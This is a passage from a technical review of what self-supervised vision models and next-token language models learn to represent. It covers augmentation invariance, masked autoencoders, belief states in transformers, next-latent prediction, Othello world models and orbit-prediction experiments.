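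average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is an altered copy of x, and the entropy H is highest when the representations fill the available range evenly.

An encoder that depends only on content makes the first term zero. It can also spread different contents evenly over the range, which gives the highest possible entropy. Any other optimal encoder must match it on both terms. If its output depended on style, some alteration would change the output and make the first term positive. If it lost part of the content, its output could not fill every dimension evenly. The best representation therefore re-encodes all of the content and nothing else.

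The theorem assumes ideal training, images that fully determine their content and style, and an output with exactly as many dimensions as the content. Every style property must have some chance of changing, but the change can be small. Under ideal training, even slight random shifts in hue would remove hue completely from the output. In practice the strength of an alteration matters, and Xiao and colleagues note that engineers have to tune it carefully.

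"Content" here means only what the alterations leave unchanged. The kind of object in the picture is content if the alterations preserve it, and colour is not content if they change it. A representation of content can still help predict style if the two are related. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, the representation predicted content almost perfectly. It predicted style with an r² of 0.07 when all the variables were independent, and 0.80 when style depended partly on content.

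Training in practice may also preserve less than the theorem guarantees. Von Kügelgen and colleagues generated images of seven kinds of three-dimensional object under coloured light. When small random crops were the main alteration, the representation predicted the background hue perfectly, but a classifier using it identified the object only 14% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding colour distortion prevented the model from matching copies of an image by colour alone. Object recognition then rose to 100%, and the r² for background hue fell to 0.02.

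Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, started from the tasks instead. Suppose a designer decides that certain changes to an input don't matter, and calls two inputs equivalent if such changes turn one into the other. A task is invariant if the probabilities of its possible answers are the same for all equivalent inputs. Let M(x) be a label that is the same for two inputs exactly when they are equivalent. Dubois and colleagues proved that a representation Z loses nothing on any invariant task if M can be worked out from Z. The smallest such Z contains only M, so it loses something on every task that isn't invariant.

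They also showed how much storage this saves. If the designer accepts up to δ bits of extra loss on any invariant task, the number of bits needed per input is

H[M(X)] − δ,

where H[M(X)] is the entropy of the label. For example, storing a hundred fair coin tosses takes 100 bits. If the order of the tosses doesn't matter, M is the number of heads, which takes about 4.4 bits on average. That number is enough for every question whose answer doesn't depend on the order, including questions nobody has thought of yet, but it can't show whether the first toss was heads. In the same way, a self-supervised representation can serve an unlimited number of future tasks and still depend on a decision about which tasks count.

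### Filling in hidden pixels

The second family does not need anyone to decide that colour or rotation is irrelevant. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its most common form, the masked autoencoder (MAE). Training divides each image into square patches and hides most of them, often 75%. An encoder produces representations of the visible patches. A smaller network, the decoder, uses these representations and placeholders for the hidden patches to predict the missing pixels. After training, engineers usually keep only the encoder.

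The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true pixels, so a feature lowers it in proportion to how much of the pixel variation the feature explains. Suppose images differ only in background brightness, which accounts for 99% of the variation, and in the shape of an animal's ears, which independently accounts for 1%. If the encoder can keep only one number and no part of the image is hidden, keeping brightness leaves an error of 1%, while keeping ear shape leaves 99%. The pixel loss therefore favours brightness, even if every later task is about animals.

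In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) found the same conflict in real photographs. They split small photographs from the TinyImageNet dataset into directions ordered by how much of the pixel variation each explains. A network trained on only the top directions, which explained 90% of the variation, classified 45% of new images correctly. A network trained on only the bottom directions, which explained 20%, classified 55% correctly. The conflict was weaker for images without backgrounds and stronger for detailed images and finer categories.

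An autoencoder with enough capacity can keep both sets of directions, but it learns the bottom ones much more slowly. The bottom directions also affect the loss so little that it barely determines whether the encoder represents them in a useful form. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories and gave one of each pair an extra loss for recognising the categories. At the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%.

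Hiding patches reduces the problem. According to Balestriero and LeCun, it raises the accuracy of an MAE's features on ImageNet from about 50% to 74%. But the best patch size varied between image collections, and on some simple ones most forms of masking made the features worse. Someone still has to choose what to hide, and the right choice depends on what the features will be used for.

### Comparing the two objectives

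Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, solved both kinds of training exactly for linear networks. If the features of the images are independent, their solutions reduce to a score for each feature. Let v be the feature's variance across images and a the variance that the random alterations add to it. The scores are

matching copies: v / (v + a)
reconstruction: v² / (v + a),

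and an encoder with room for k features keeps the k with the highest scores. The table works this out for some invented values.

| Feature | v | a | Score for matching | Score for reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50 |
| Petal colour | 9 | 27 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Petal shape | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

With room for only two features, matching drops the petals' colour and reconstruction drops their shape, although both methods use the same images and alterations. If a is the same for every feature, both scores rise with v, so the alterations don't change how the features are ranked. This agrees with Balestriero and LeCun's proof that adding equal random noise to all pixels can't make reconstruction more useful for later tasks.

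More images would not help either, because the scores depend only on v and a. Van Assel and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where the same label appears with many different backgrounds, so a network can learn from enough examples that the background is irrelevant. In one of their experiments, thick artificial fog damaged self-supervised features much more than supervised ones. Adding light fog to the training alterations made the self-supervised features separate the categories better.

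Reconstruction is preferable when the irrelevant features are weak, because it ignores them without help from the alterations, but matching is preferable when they are strong, because it needs less help than reconstruction does. Van Assel and colleagues tested this by corrupting photographs with pixelation, noise and blur. As the corruption went from mild to severe, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell by about 25% of its starting value with MAE features and about 11% with DINO features.

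### Newer models and transfer

These results come from linear theory and fairly small networks, and the choice of alterations seems to matter less at larger scale. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) studied DINOv2, which combines the two families by matching altered copies and predicting the representations of hidden patches rather than their pixels. They removed every alteration except fixed-scale cropping and masking, and trained the network on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet. A linear classifier on its features still reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet.

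In another version, Moutakanni and colleagues gave both copies of an image the same random colour changes. This adds variety to the training images without rewarding the network for ignoring colour. Accuracy on ImageNet was slightly lower than when each copy was changed separately, but well above 80% in both cases. They conclude that, at this scale, alterations help mainly by adding variety.

Removing alterations also improved transfer to some unfamiliar kinds of image. The version with only cropping and masking did better than the original on five of six collections of satellite and medical images. But a version with crops of varying scale and no colour changes lost four percentage points on traffic signs. Even the simplest version is trained to ignore how a picture is framed.

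Yang, Li and colleagues took the opposite route and improved pixel reconstruction. Their model, Pixio, has a deeper decoder than the original MAE, hides larger blocks of each image and was trained on two billion images. The deeper decoder addresses a problem in the original, whose encoder produced its most useful features before its last layers. In one 32-layer encoder, they were in about the 20th layer. The researchers suspect that the later layers were modelling fine detail, which is the decoder's job.

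Pixio estimated the distance to each point in photographs of rooms more accurately than DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2. With frozen features and a linear readout, Pixio's estimates were close to the truth for 90.8% of points and DINOv3's for 76.3%. With a more powerful readout, the figures were 95.5% and 93.2%. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from what the features emphasize, because DINOv3's features contained much of the same information in a form that a linear readout could not use. Pixio also did better at reconstructing three-dimensional scenes, and about as well at labelling the regions of an image.

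People also influence the features by choosing the training images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images selected because they resembled standard test collections. Pixio's designers avoided this, but they favoured images that were hard to reconstruct and filtered out many that were mostly text. In one test of distance estimation, Pixio did slightly worse than DINOv3 on street scenes, which its designers attribute to training it on fewer driving images.

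Supervised and image-text models depend more directly on human choices. Yang, Li and colleagues argue that class labels and captions mainly describe the objects and attributes people tend to name, and often leave out lighting and spatial arrangement. They accept that image-text models are now better suited to classifying images, so they test Pixio mostly on distance, shape and regions. *DINOv3* (2025) also mostly uses such tests to compare its frozen features with those of image-text models such as SigLIP 2. Which kind of training transfers best therefore depends on whether the new task is to name what is in a picture or to measure its layout.

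### Similarities among 64 vision models

Ciernik and colleagues (*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, 2025) compared 64 vision models trained with labels, with captions or by self-supervision. For each of 23 image collections, they used CKA to measure how similar every pair of models' representations was. They then checked whether pairs that were relatively similar on one collection were also relatively similar on another. For example, if model A is more similar to B than to C on photographs of flowers, is it also more similar to B on medical images?

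How similar two models' representations were on one collection of images often predicted how similar they were on another, with an average correlation of 0.76. The correlation depended most on the models' training objective, less on their size, and hardly at all on their architecture. Similarities among self-supervised models were the most stable across collections, and those between supervised and image-text models were the least stable.

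Image-text models had the most similar representations. The similarities between self-supervised models were lower but stable, so their stability is not evidence that self-supervision leads every model to the same representation. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie features to particular categories, which makes the features less reliable on images outside those categories.

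They also mention other possible explanations. Self-supervised objectives vary widely, and this variety may itself make the similarities between such models more stable. The researchers usually took supervised features from the layer just before the output, but took self-supervised features from a layer that may be further from the training task. The effects of objective and dataset size were also hard to separate, because only image-text models had trained on the largest datasets.

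The link between similarity and performance also varied. On datasets limited to one kind of subject, such as flowers, models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations, and no two accurate models had very different ones. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied scenes contain many cues for recognising an object, while fewer features distinguish closely related flowers.

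## What perfect next-token prediction requires

In self-supervised vision training, people decide what matters in an image, either by choosing how to alter it or by choosing how to measure errors. Pretraining a language model seems to leave them less to decide. The loss after tokens x₁ to xₜ is the usual classification loss, −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). It has no term for a later task, and nobody lists features of the text that the network should ignore.

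Low loss at every position also requires a good model of whole sequences. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply to give the probability of the sequence, so the losses add up to −log p(x₁, …, x_T). A network that predicts the next token perfectly after every possible beginning therefore determines the probability of every possible text. In principle, one could use its outputs to calculate the chance that a story ends with a wedding, or that a text continues in any other way. This is the main argument for calling next-token prediction a neutral objective, but it concerns only the network's outputs. The internal activity that produces them may be organised in many ways.

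### Belief states and causal states

A belief state is a summary of the past that is sufficient to predict the whole future. For networks, *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) defines a belief state for the text so far as a list of numbers from which some procedure, given nothing else, can generate continuations with the correct probabilities.

The full text so far always contains enough information for the best possible prediction, but a predictor may not need to remember all of it. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, put two histories in the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for all possible futures. They proved that no other summary that predicts equally well needs less memory, and that the smallest such summary is essentially unique. Their method for finding the causal states first groups histories that give the same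 probabilities for the next observation. It then splits the groups using the next two observations, then the next three, and so on until no group splits further.

For example, suppose a walker moves along a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Each text gives the starting position and then records every step as L or R. At positions 2, 3 and 4, the walker is equally likely to step left or right. At position 1 it can only step right, and at position 5 it can only step left. The table gives the probabilities of the next two steps.

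| Position | LL | LR | RL | RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

A system that only has to predict one step can treat positions 2, 3 and 4 as the same. Two steps are enough to tell all five positions apart, so each position is a separate causal state. Merging different world states that allow the same next tokens is called next-token coarsening. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports signs of it in models trained on the board game Othello.

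A system that predicts the whole walk from a running summary loses accuracy if it merges the middle three positions. Suppose its summary records only that the walker is in one of those three, and the next token is L. The walker could now be at 1, 2 or 3. If these are equally likely, the system's best prediction is a 2/3 probability of a step to the right. The correct probability is 1 at position 1 and 1/2 at the other two.

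Causal states depend on what the text records, though not on any later task. If the text recorded only whether the walker was at an end of the line, positions 2 and 4 would have the same possible futures, as would 1 and 5, so three causal states would be enough. The people who choose the data therefore still influence what a perfect predictor has to distinguish.

The loss also gives some distinctions more weight than others. On the five-position line, the walker spends a quarter of the time at the ends, so knowing the position lowers the average loss from 1 bit per step to 0.75. On a line of 101 positions, the walker spends only 1% of the time at the ends, and knowing the position lowers the loss by only 0.01 bits per step. A perfect predictor needs this information in both cases, but a network trained on the longer line could ignore it and still be very close to perfect.

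### Belief geometry in small transformers

The walker's position is always known, but an observer usually has to infer the state of the world. A hidden Markov model is a simple source of such data. At each step it moves between hidden states and emits a token. Let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a model in state i emits token x and moves to state j. If η lists the observer's probabilities for the hidden states, Bayes' rule gives the new list after token x:

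η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

This list is a belief state, because the probabilities of the hidden states determine the probabilities of everything that follows.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a source that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who starts without knowing the phase and sees 0 and then 1 knows that the random bit is next. If the observer instead sees 1 and then 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next token is 0 with probability 1/2 in both cases, but the token after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second.

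Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict tokens from sources like this. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about the current state is three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers fitted a linear probe to the network's 64-dimensional final-layer activity and found a plane in which the activity formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the probe on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the probe placed every point at the centre of the triangle.

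Mess3 can't show whether a network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next token, because Mess3's beliefs and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*). The paper also found belief states in six open language models that had seen such data only in a prompt.

A second source in the 2024 experiments provides a better test. It emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Once an observer knows where each group of three begins, the first bit does not help predict the second but is needed to predict the third. The source has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Distances between the beliefs the probe recovered matched distances between the true belief states well (R² of 0.95) but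 matched differences in next-token probabilities poorly (R² of 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that did not affect the next token. The probe recovered the full pattern only from the activity of all the layers together.

Perfect prediction doesn't require a network to represent these beliefs linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves the three-bit task perfectly without doing so. They also did not test whether their own networks used the beliefs to make predictions. Their sources had only three to five hidden states. For a board game or natural language, a full belief state would need more dimensions than a network has. The network would have to compress it, and the theory does not yet predict what information the network would lose.

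*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic test, in which a hidden variable with eight states influences ordinary-looking text. A model trained on this text contained a noisy version of the ideal observer's beliefs. However, the match was almost as close (R² about 0.08 lower) for a control model that had seen the eight states equally often but had not learned how one follows another. Much of the match probably came from recognising the current state from the latest words, which takes little knowledge of the hidden process.

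### How a transformer builds a belief

Bayes' rule works step by step, with each belief calculated from the one before. A transformer instead uses attention, which lets each position take in weighted information from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, studied how one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 handle this mismatch. The attention step came close to computing

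P(S) + sum over past tokens z of [P(S | z) − P(S)],

where S is the current hidden state. Each bracket is the change that one past token would make to the belief if it were the only evidence. The sum is only an approximation because it ignores how the tokens interact. The rest of the layer, which processes each position separately, then bent this approximate pattern into the correct one.

The theory also predicts the attention weights. If x is the probability of switching to each of the other two hidden states, the influence of a token n steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. With x = 0.15, each step back multiplies the influence by 0.55, and the trained weights closely matched this pattern. When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the influence should alternate in sign. A single attention head, the unit that computes one set of weights, can't produce this alternation because its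 weights can't be negative. As predicted, networks with one head formed an incomplete pattern and made worse predictions, and adding a second head solved the problem.

When a world has several independent parts, a transformer can use far fewer dimensions by tracking each part separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data marked the five processes as separate. Representing all their combinations would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a separate belief about each process takes only two, or ten in total. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity, and the network represented the processes along nearly perpendicular directions.

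The researchers then replaced some tokens at random, which makes the ideal beliefs about the five parts depend on each other, so keeping those beliefs separate loses information that would improve predictions. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions early in training. At high noise levels they later used more dimensions, but when 20% of the tokens were random they stayed close to the separate form. What a network keeps can therefore depend on what is easy to learn as well as on the objective. The experiments do not test whether networks keep distinctions that matter only for later outputs, because the belief about each part corresponded exactly to the probabilities of that part's next output.

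### What the output layer can leave out

Hu and colleagues proved that perfect next-token prediction does not guarantee a belief state at the output layer. Their proof uses two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. After the first letter, the next is always C, so the network can produce the same final-layer activity for A as for B. After the second letter its activity must differ, because one sequence continues with A and the other with B. This network has the lowest possible loss, which is one bit for the unpredictable first letter and zero for the others. Yet its final-layer activity after the first letter contains no information about how the sequence ends.

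Predicting several tokens at once doesn't solve the problem. In the four sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, D means that the last two letters are the same and S means that they differ. After either D or S, the second and third letters are each equally likely to be A or B. A network that gives separate probabilities for each future position can therefore represent D and S identically, even though they lead to different pairs.

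These theorems are compatible with the belief states found in small transformers because a transformer doesn't have to pass a summary from one step to the next. When it predicts the letter after AC, attention can retrieve information from the first position, where the early layers still distinguish A from B. A recurrent network has only its memory, so if it merged A and B after the first letter, it could not tell them apart later. Shai and colleagues (2024) say that an earlier result by Shalizi and Crutchfield implies that a recurrent network needs a full belief state in its memory to predict as well as possible. For transformers, they only hypothesize that the belief state must be present across the layers at each position. In their three-bit experiment, the belief state was indeed missing from the final layer and spread over the others.

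On the five-position line, a transformer can compute the walker's position by adding the number of R steps to the starting position and subtracting the number of L steps. Because it can repeat this calculation from the text at every step, its final layer can merge positions 2, 3 and 4 without harming later predictions. Even the earlier layers only have to detect whether the walker is at an end, although counting the steps may be the easiest way to do so. Perfect prediction alone therefore does not require the belief states found in trained transformers. Their presence is evidence about the solutions that training tends to find.

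Training puts some pressure on a transformer to prepare for later tokens, because it adjusts the activity at earlier positions to reduce errors at later ones. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) compares two explanations for why earlier activity contains information about later tokens. The network may compute this information specifically for later use, or the information may be a by-product of predicting the next token. A transformer trained on artificial data learned to compute information in advance. For natural language, the by-product explanation fitted better, especially in small models, but preparation was more important in larger models.

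Hu and colleagues changed the objective so that the output layer has to receive a belief state. Their Belief State Transformer encodes the beginning of a text and, separately, some later part of it. From the two encodings, it predicts both the token just after the beginning and the token just before the later part. If both predictions are perfect, one can reconstruct the future backwards from the encoding of the beginning alone. One starts with the later part empty and predicts the last token of the text, then adds that token to the later part and predicts the one before it, and so on. The encoding of the beginning must therefore contain everything relevant to the future. In the first example, the network has to predict the last letter straight after A or B, so it can't merge them.

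They tested this on a route-finding puzzle in which several arms lead out from a central point, and the network must list the steps to a given goal. After the first step, each point has only one way onward. A network given ordinary next-token training quickly learned to follow an arm but chose the arm at random, so with five arms it succeeded at most a fifth of the time. The Belief State Transformer solved every version tested. In a small version of the puzzle, a probe could recover all the future steps from the Belief State Transformer's activity, but only some of them from the ordinary network's. A perfect next-token predictor would also have chosen the right arm, so the ordinary network failed because the task is hard to learn. The proof about ACA and BCB, however, applies even to a network that has learned perfectly.

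### Next-latent prediction

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposed a change that needs less compute. A transformer learns to predict tokens as usual, while a small extra network predicts the transformer's next final-layer activity, hₜ₊₁, from its current activity, hₜ, and the next token. This prediction is an auxiliary task, like those of MR.Q, and developers can discard the extra network after training.

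If both kinds of prediction are perfect, hₜ is a belief state. It gives the probabilities of the next token, and together with that token it gives hₜ₊₁, which gives the probabilities of the token after that, and so on to the end of the text. On the five-position line, the step after a move left from position 2 must be to the right, but after a move left from position 3 it can go either way, so the activity at positions 2 and 3 must differ. Predicting one step ahead is enough for the proof, and *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) uses this version.

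The proof guarantees that hₜ keeps enough information, but not that it drops the rest, since a network that recorded the entire walk in hₜ would also satisfy both conditions. The error in predicting hₜ₊₁ can also be misleading by itself, because it falls to zero if the activity is always the same. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends reporting this error with the token error and the number of independent directions in the activity.

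Whether training produces compact belief states therefore has to be tested by experiment. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns. In a standard test on familiar kinds of route, every model's top prediction was always a legal turn. The table compares three of the training methods on three other measures. The first is roughly how many directions the final-layer activity uses. The second is how often a model continues the same way after two different routes to the same intersection, when the destination is the same. The third is how often it completes a legal route between new endpoints when random turns replace most of its choices.

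| Training objective | Directions used | Same continuation | Legal routes despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 160.1 | 65% | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 57.7 | 64% | 95% |
| Next token and next latent | 52.7 | 71% | 95% |

Next-latent prediction did best or equal best on all three, but it fell short of a perfect map, which would give the same continuation every time. Multi-token prediction achieved most of the same compression and was just as robust to detours, even though it doesn't guarantee a belief state. The pattern was similar in Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Next-token training solved 33.1% of the problems, and next-latent prediction one step ahead solved 54.8%. When both methods predicted up to eight steps ahead, next-latent prediction solved 58.7% and multi-token prediction 57.3%.

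Teoh and colleagues measured the representations more directly in a test on children's stories. They froze the trained models and fitted linear probes to predict tokens up to 20 places ahead. Probes on the models with next-latent training predicted distant tokens best, and they predicted the next token as well as probes on ordinarily trained models. Shi, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models*, note that the small extra network's errors build up when it predicts many steps in a row, and they add a more abstract representation to reduce these errors.

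The benefits were much smaller in ordinary language modelling. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Average accuracy on eight standard tests was 58.8% with next-token training and 59.2% with the better of two next-latent versions, but next-latent training made predictions of new text from the same source slightly worse.

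## What models trained on next-token prediction learn in practice

A perfect next-token predictor has some freedom in what it represents, and real networks predict imperfectly. To find out what real networks learn, researchers have mostly used settings where the true state of the world is known, such as board games and planetary orbits.

### Boards, places and dates

The best-known experiments use Othello, a game on an eight-by-eight board in which each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs and change their colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because the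 error rate was still only 0.02% for a network trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

The researchers then trained probes to predict, from the network's activity, whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong over 20% of the time, only slightly less often than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. When the researchers edited the activity until the probe's output matched a different board, the network's predictions also changed, so the network was using this information.

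The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label each disc black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe trained on these labels recovers the board almost perfectly from the deeper layers, as Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) reported in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. This encoding suits the task because the same rule for finding legal moves works for both players.

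In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models. Trained on all the synthetic games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%, far above the less than 0.2% expected if errors on the two moves were independent. Testing only single moves can therefore overstate how well a model has learned the game.

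Models trained on ordinary text also contain information about the real world. Gurnee and Tegmark found that projecting a language model's representations onto a suitable plane can reveal a map of the world (cited in Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026, *From Kepler to Newton*). Models can also contain information about time, such as the birth years that Emneby and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B.

### The inductive bias probe

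These experiments test what a network contains and uses on its original task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested what a network relies on when it learns something new from a few examples. Many rules can fit the same few examples equally well, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of those rules rather than others. If an Othello network's world model is the board, the rules it learns should depend only on the state of the board.

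Their test, the inductive bias probe, works as follows for Othello:

1. Give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network to predict the label from the list of moves, using 100 examples.
3. Record the copy's answers for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, and compare the answers for pairs of inputs.

Let φ(x) be the board that results from the moves x, and let m(x) be the fine-tuned network's answer. The two scores are

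respecting states: P(m(x) = m(x′)) when φ(x) = φ(x′)
distinguishing states: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′),

averaged over the sets of labels and rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. For example, the same moves in a different order can lead to the same board, and the answers should then agree. Different boards have independent labels, so their answers should agree only by chance. A network that always answers 1 respects states perfectly but doesn't distinguish them at all.

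The table compares networks pretrained on Othello games with networks that were fine-tuned without pretraining. All the designs except the transformer carry a memory from one move to the next.

| Network | Respecting, untrained | Respecting, pretrained | Distinguishing, untrained | Distinguishing, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
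| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The pretrained networks' top predictions were legal moves over 99% of the time, yet none came close to a perfect score on both measures. A high score for distinguishing boards means little by itself. The untrained RNN scored 0.990 because it answered inconsistently even for the same board, and pretraining made it more consistent. The transformer showed the clearest loss, as its score for distinguishing boards fell from 0.843 to 0.624 while its score for respecting them hardly changed.

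### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were merging different states that allow the same next tokens, which is called next-token coarsening. To test this, they compared pairs of different boards that had the same legal moves with pairs that had different legal moves. The pretrained transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing boards in the same-move pairs and 0.625 in the different-move pairs, and the other four designs showed the same pattern. They also fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board. When it got some discs wrong, its board often still had exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

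The training objective can explain this. In games of random moves, every legal move is equally likely, so two boards with the same legal moves have identical next-token probabilities. Predicting the next move therefore doesn't require the network to distinguish them. Boards that share a set of legal moves are like the dogs and cats that share the label "animal" in the earlier example. Training a network to predict which player has more discs would favor a different grouping. Next-token coarsening is therefore a form of goal-relativity, even though the objective is only to predict the data and nobody had a later task in mind.

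How a network groups boards also depends on who played the games it is trained on. Experts might prefer different moves on two boards with the same legal moves, and training on expert games would then reward the network for distinguishing the two boards.

As with the walker on the five-position line, later moves can reveal the difference between two boards, but a transformer doesn't have to store that difference in advance. Vafa and colleagues tested a similar five-position walk, and the pretrained transformer scored lowest of the five designs on both measures.

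But coarsening accounts for only a small part of the transformer's low score on Othello. The overall score for distinguishing boards, 0.624, is an average over all pairs of different boards. It is almost the same as the score for pairs with different legal moves, 0.625, so pairs with the same legal moves can have made up only about 1% of the total. The network's answers were also too similar for the other 99%. It may partly merge boards that share most of their legal moves, but we can't tell from these scores.

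The test is also severe. Each board has its own random label, so a network loses points for giving similar answers for boards that differ by a single disc, though doing so is often a sensible way to generalise. Boards with the same legal moves may also simply have more discs in common.

Pretraining clearly helped when the new task was naturally related to the board. The pretrained transformer correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. In the original test, using 500 examples instead of 100 raised the pretrained transformer's score for distinguishing boards to 0.853 but lowered its score for respecting them to 0.578. Together with the linear probes, these results suggest that next-token training had more effect on how much the network used information about the board than on whether it retained that information. The network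 did retain it, but what it learned from a few examples did not reliably depend on the board.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its R² on new systems was above 0.9999. Even repeating each planet's last position would already give an R² above 0.998, but the transformer's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's.

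According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of this force. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one of them, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. When a simple program received the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the search found the correct law from its predictions all five times.

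Part of the difficulty is that a planet's mass, m₁, has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. A list of positions therefore contains almost no information about m₁, and even a perfect predictor of positions could ignore it. To allow for this, the researchers included two known force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so the model only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, but the resulting formula was still wrong.

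### Kepler, Newton and the context window

Liu and colleagues traced part of the failure to the format of the data. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, each covering a small range of values. Every token started with a random representation, so neighbouring positions were initially as unrelated as distant ones. Training only partly corrected this. A linear probe reconstructed the coordinates from the trained token representations with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted in the reconstructed coordinates became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances or the forces that depend on them.

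The researchers therefore gave a new transformer the coordinates as continuous numbers. Small errors built up over long predictions and could send a planet into the sun in the predicted orbit. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much better at recovering from its own errors. With the best settings for each format, continuous numbers gave more accurate predictions than tokens for every amount of training data they tested.

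The network's representations then depended on its context window, the number of past positions it could use. With a window of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and orientation of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less precisely (about 0.9). With a window of two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less precisely (about 0.9). Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, because Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

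A standard approximation helps to explain the difference. If rₜ is the planet's position at step t, aₜ its acceleration and Δt the time between steps, then

rₜ₊₁ ≈ 2rₜ − rₜ₋₁ + aₜ(Δt)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. A network that has the last two positions therefore needs only the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. A network with 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

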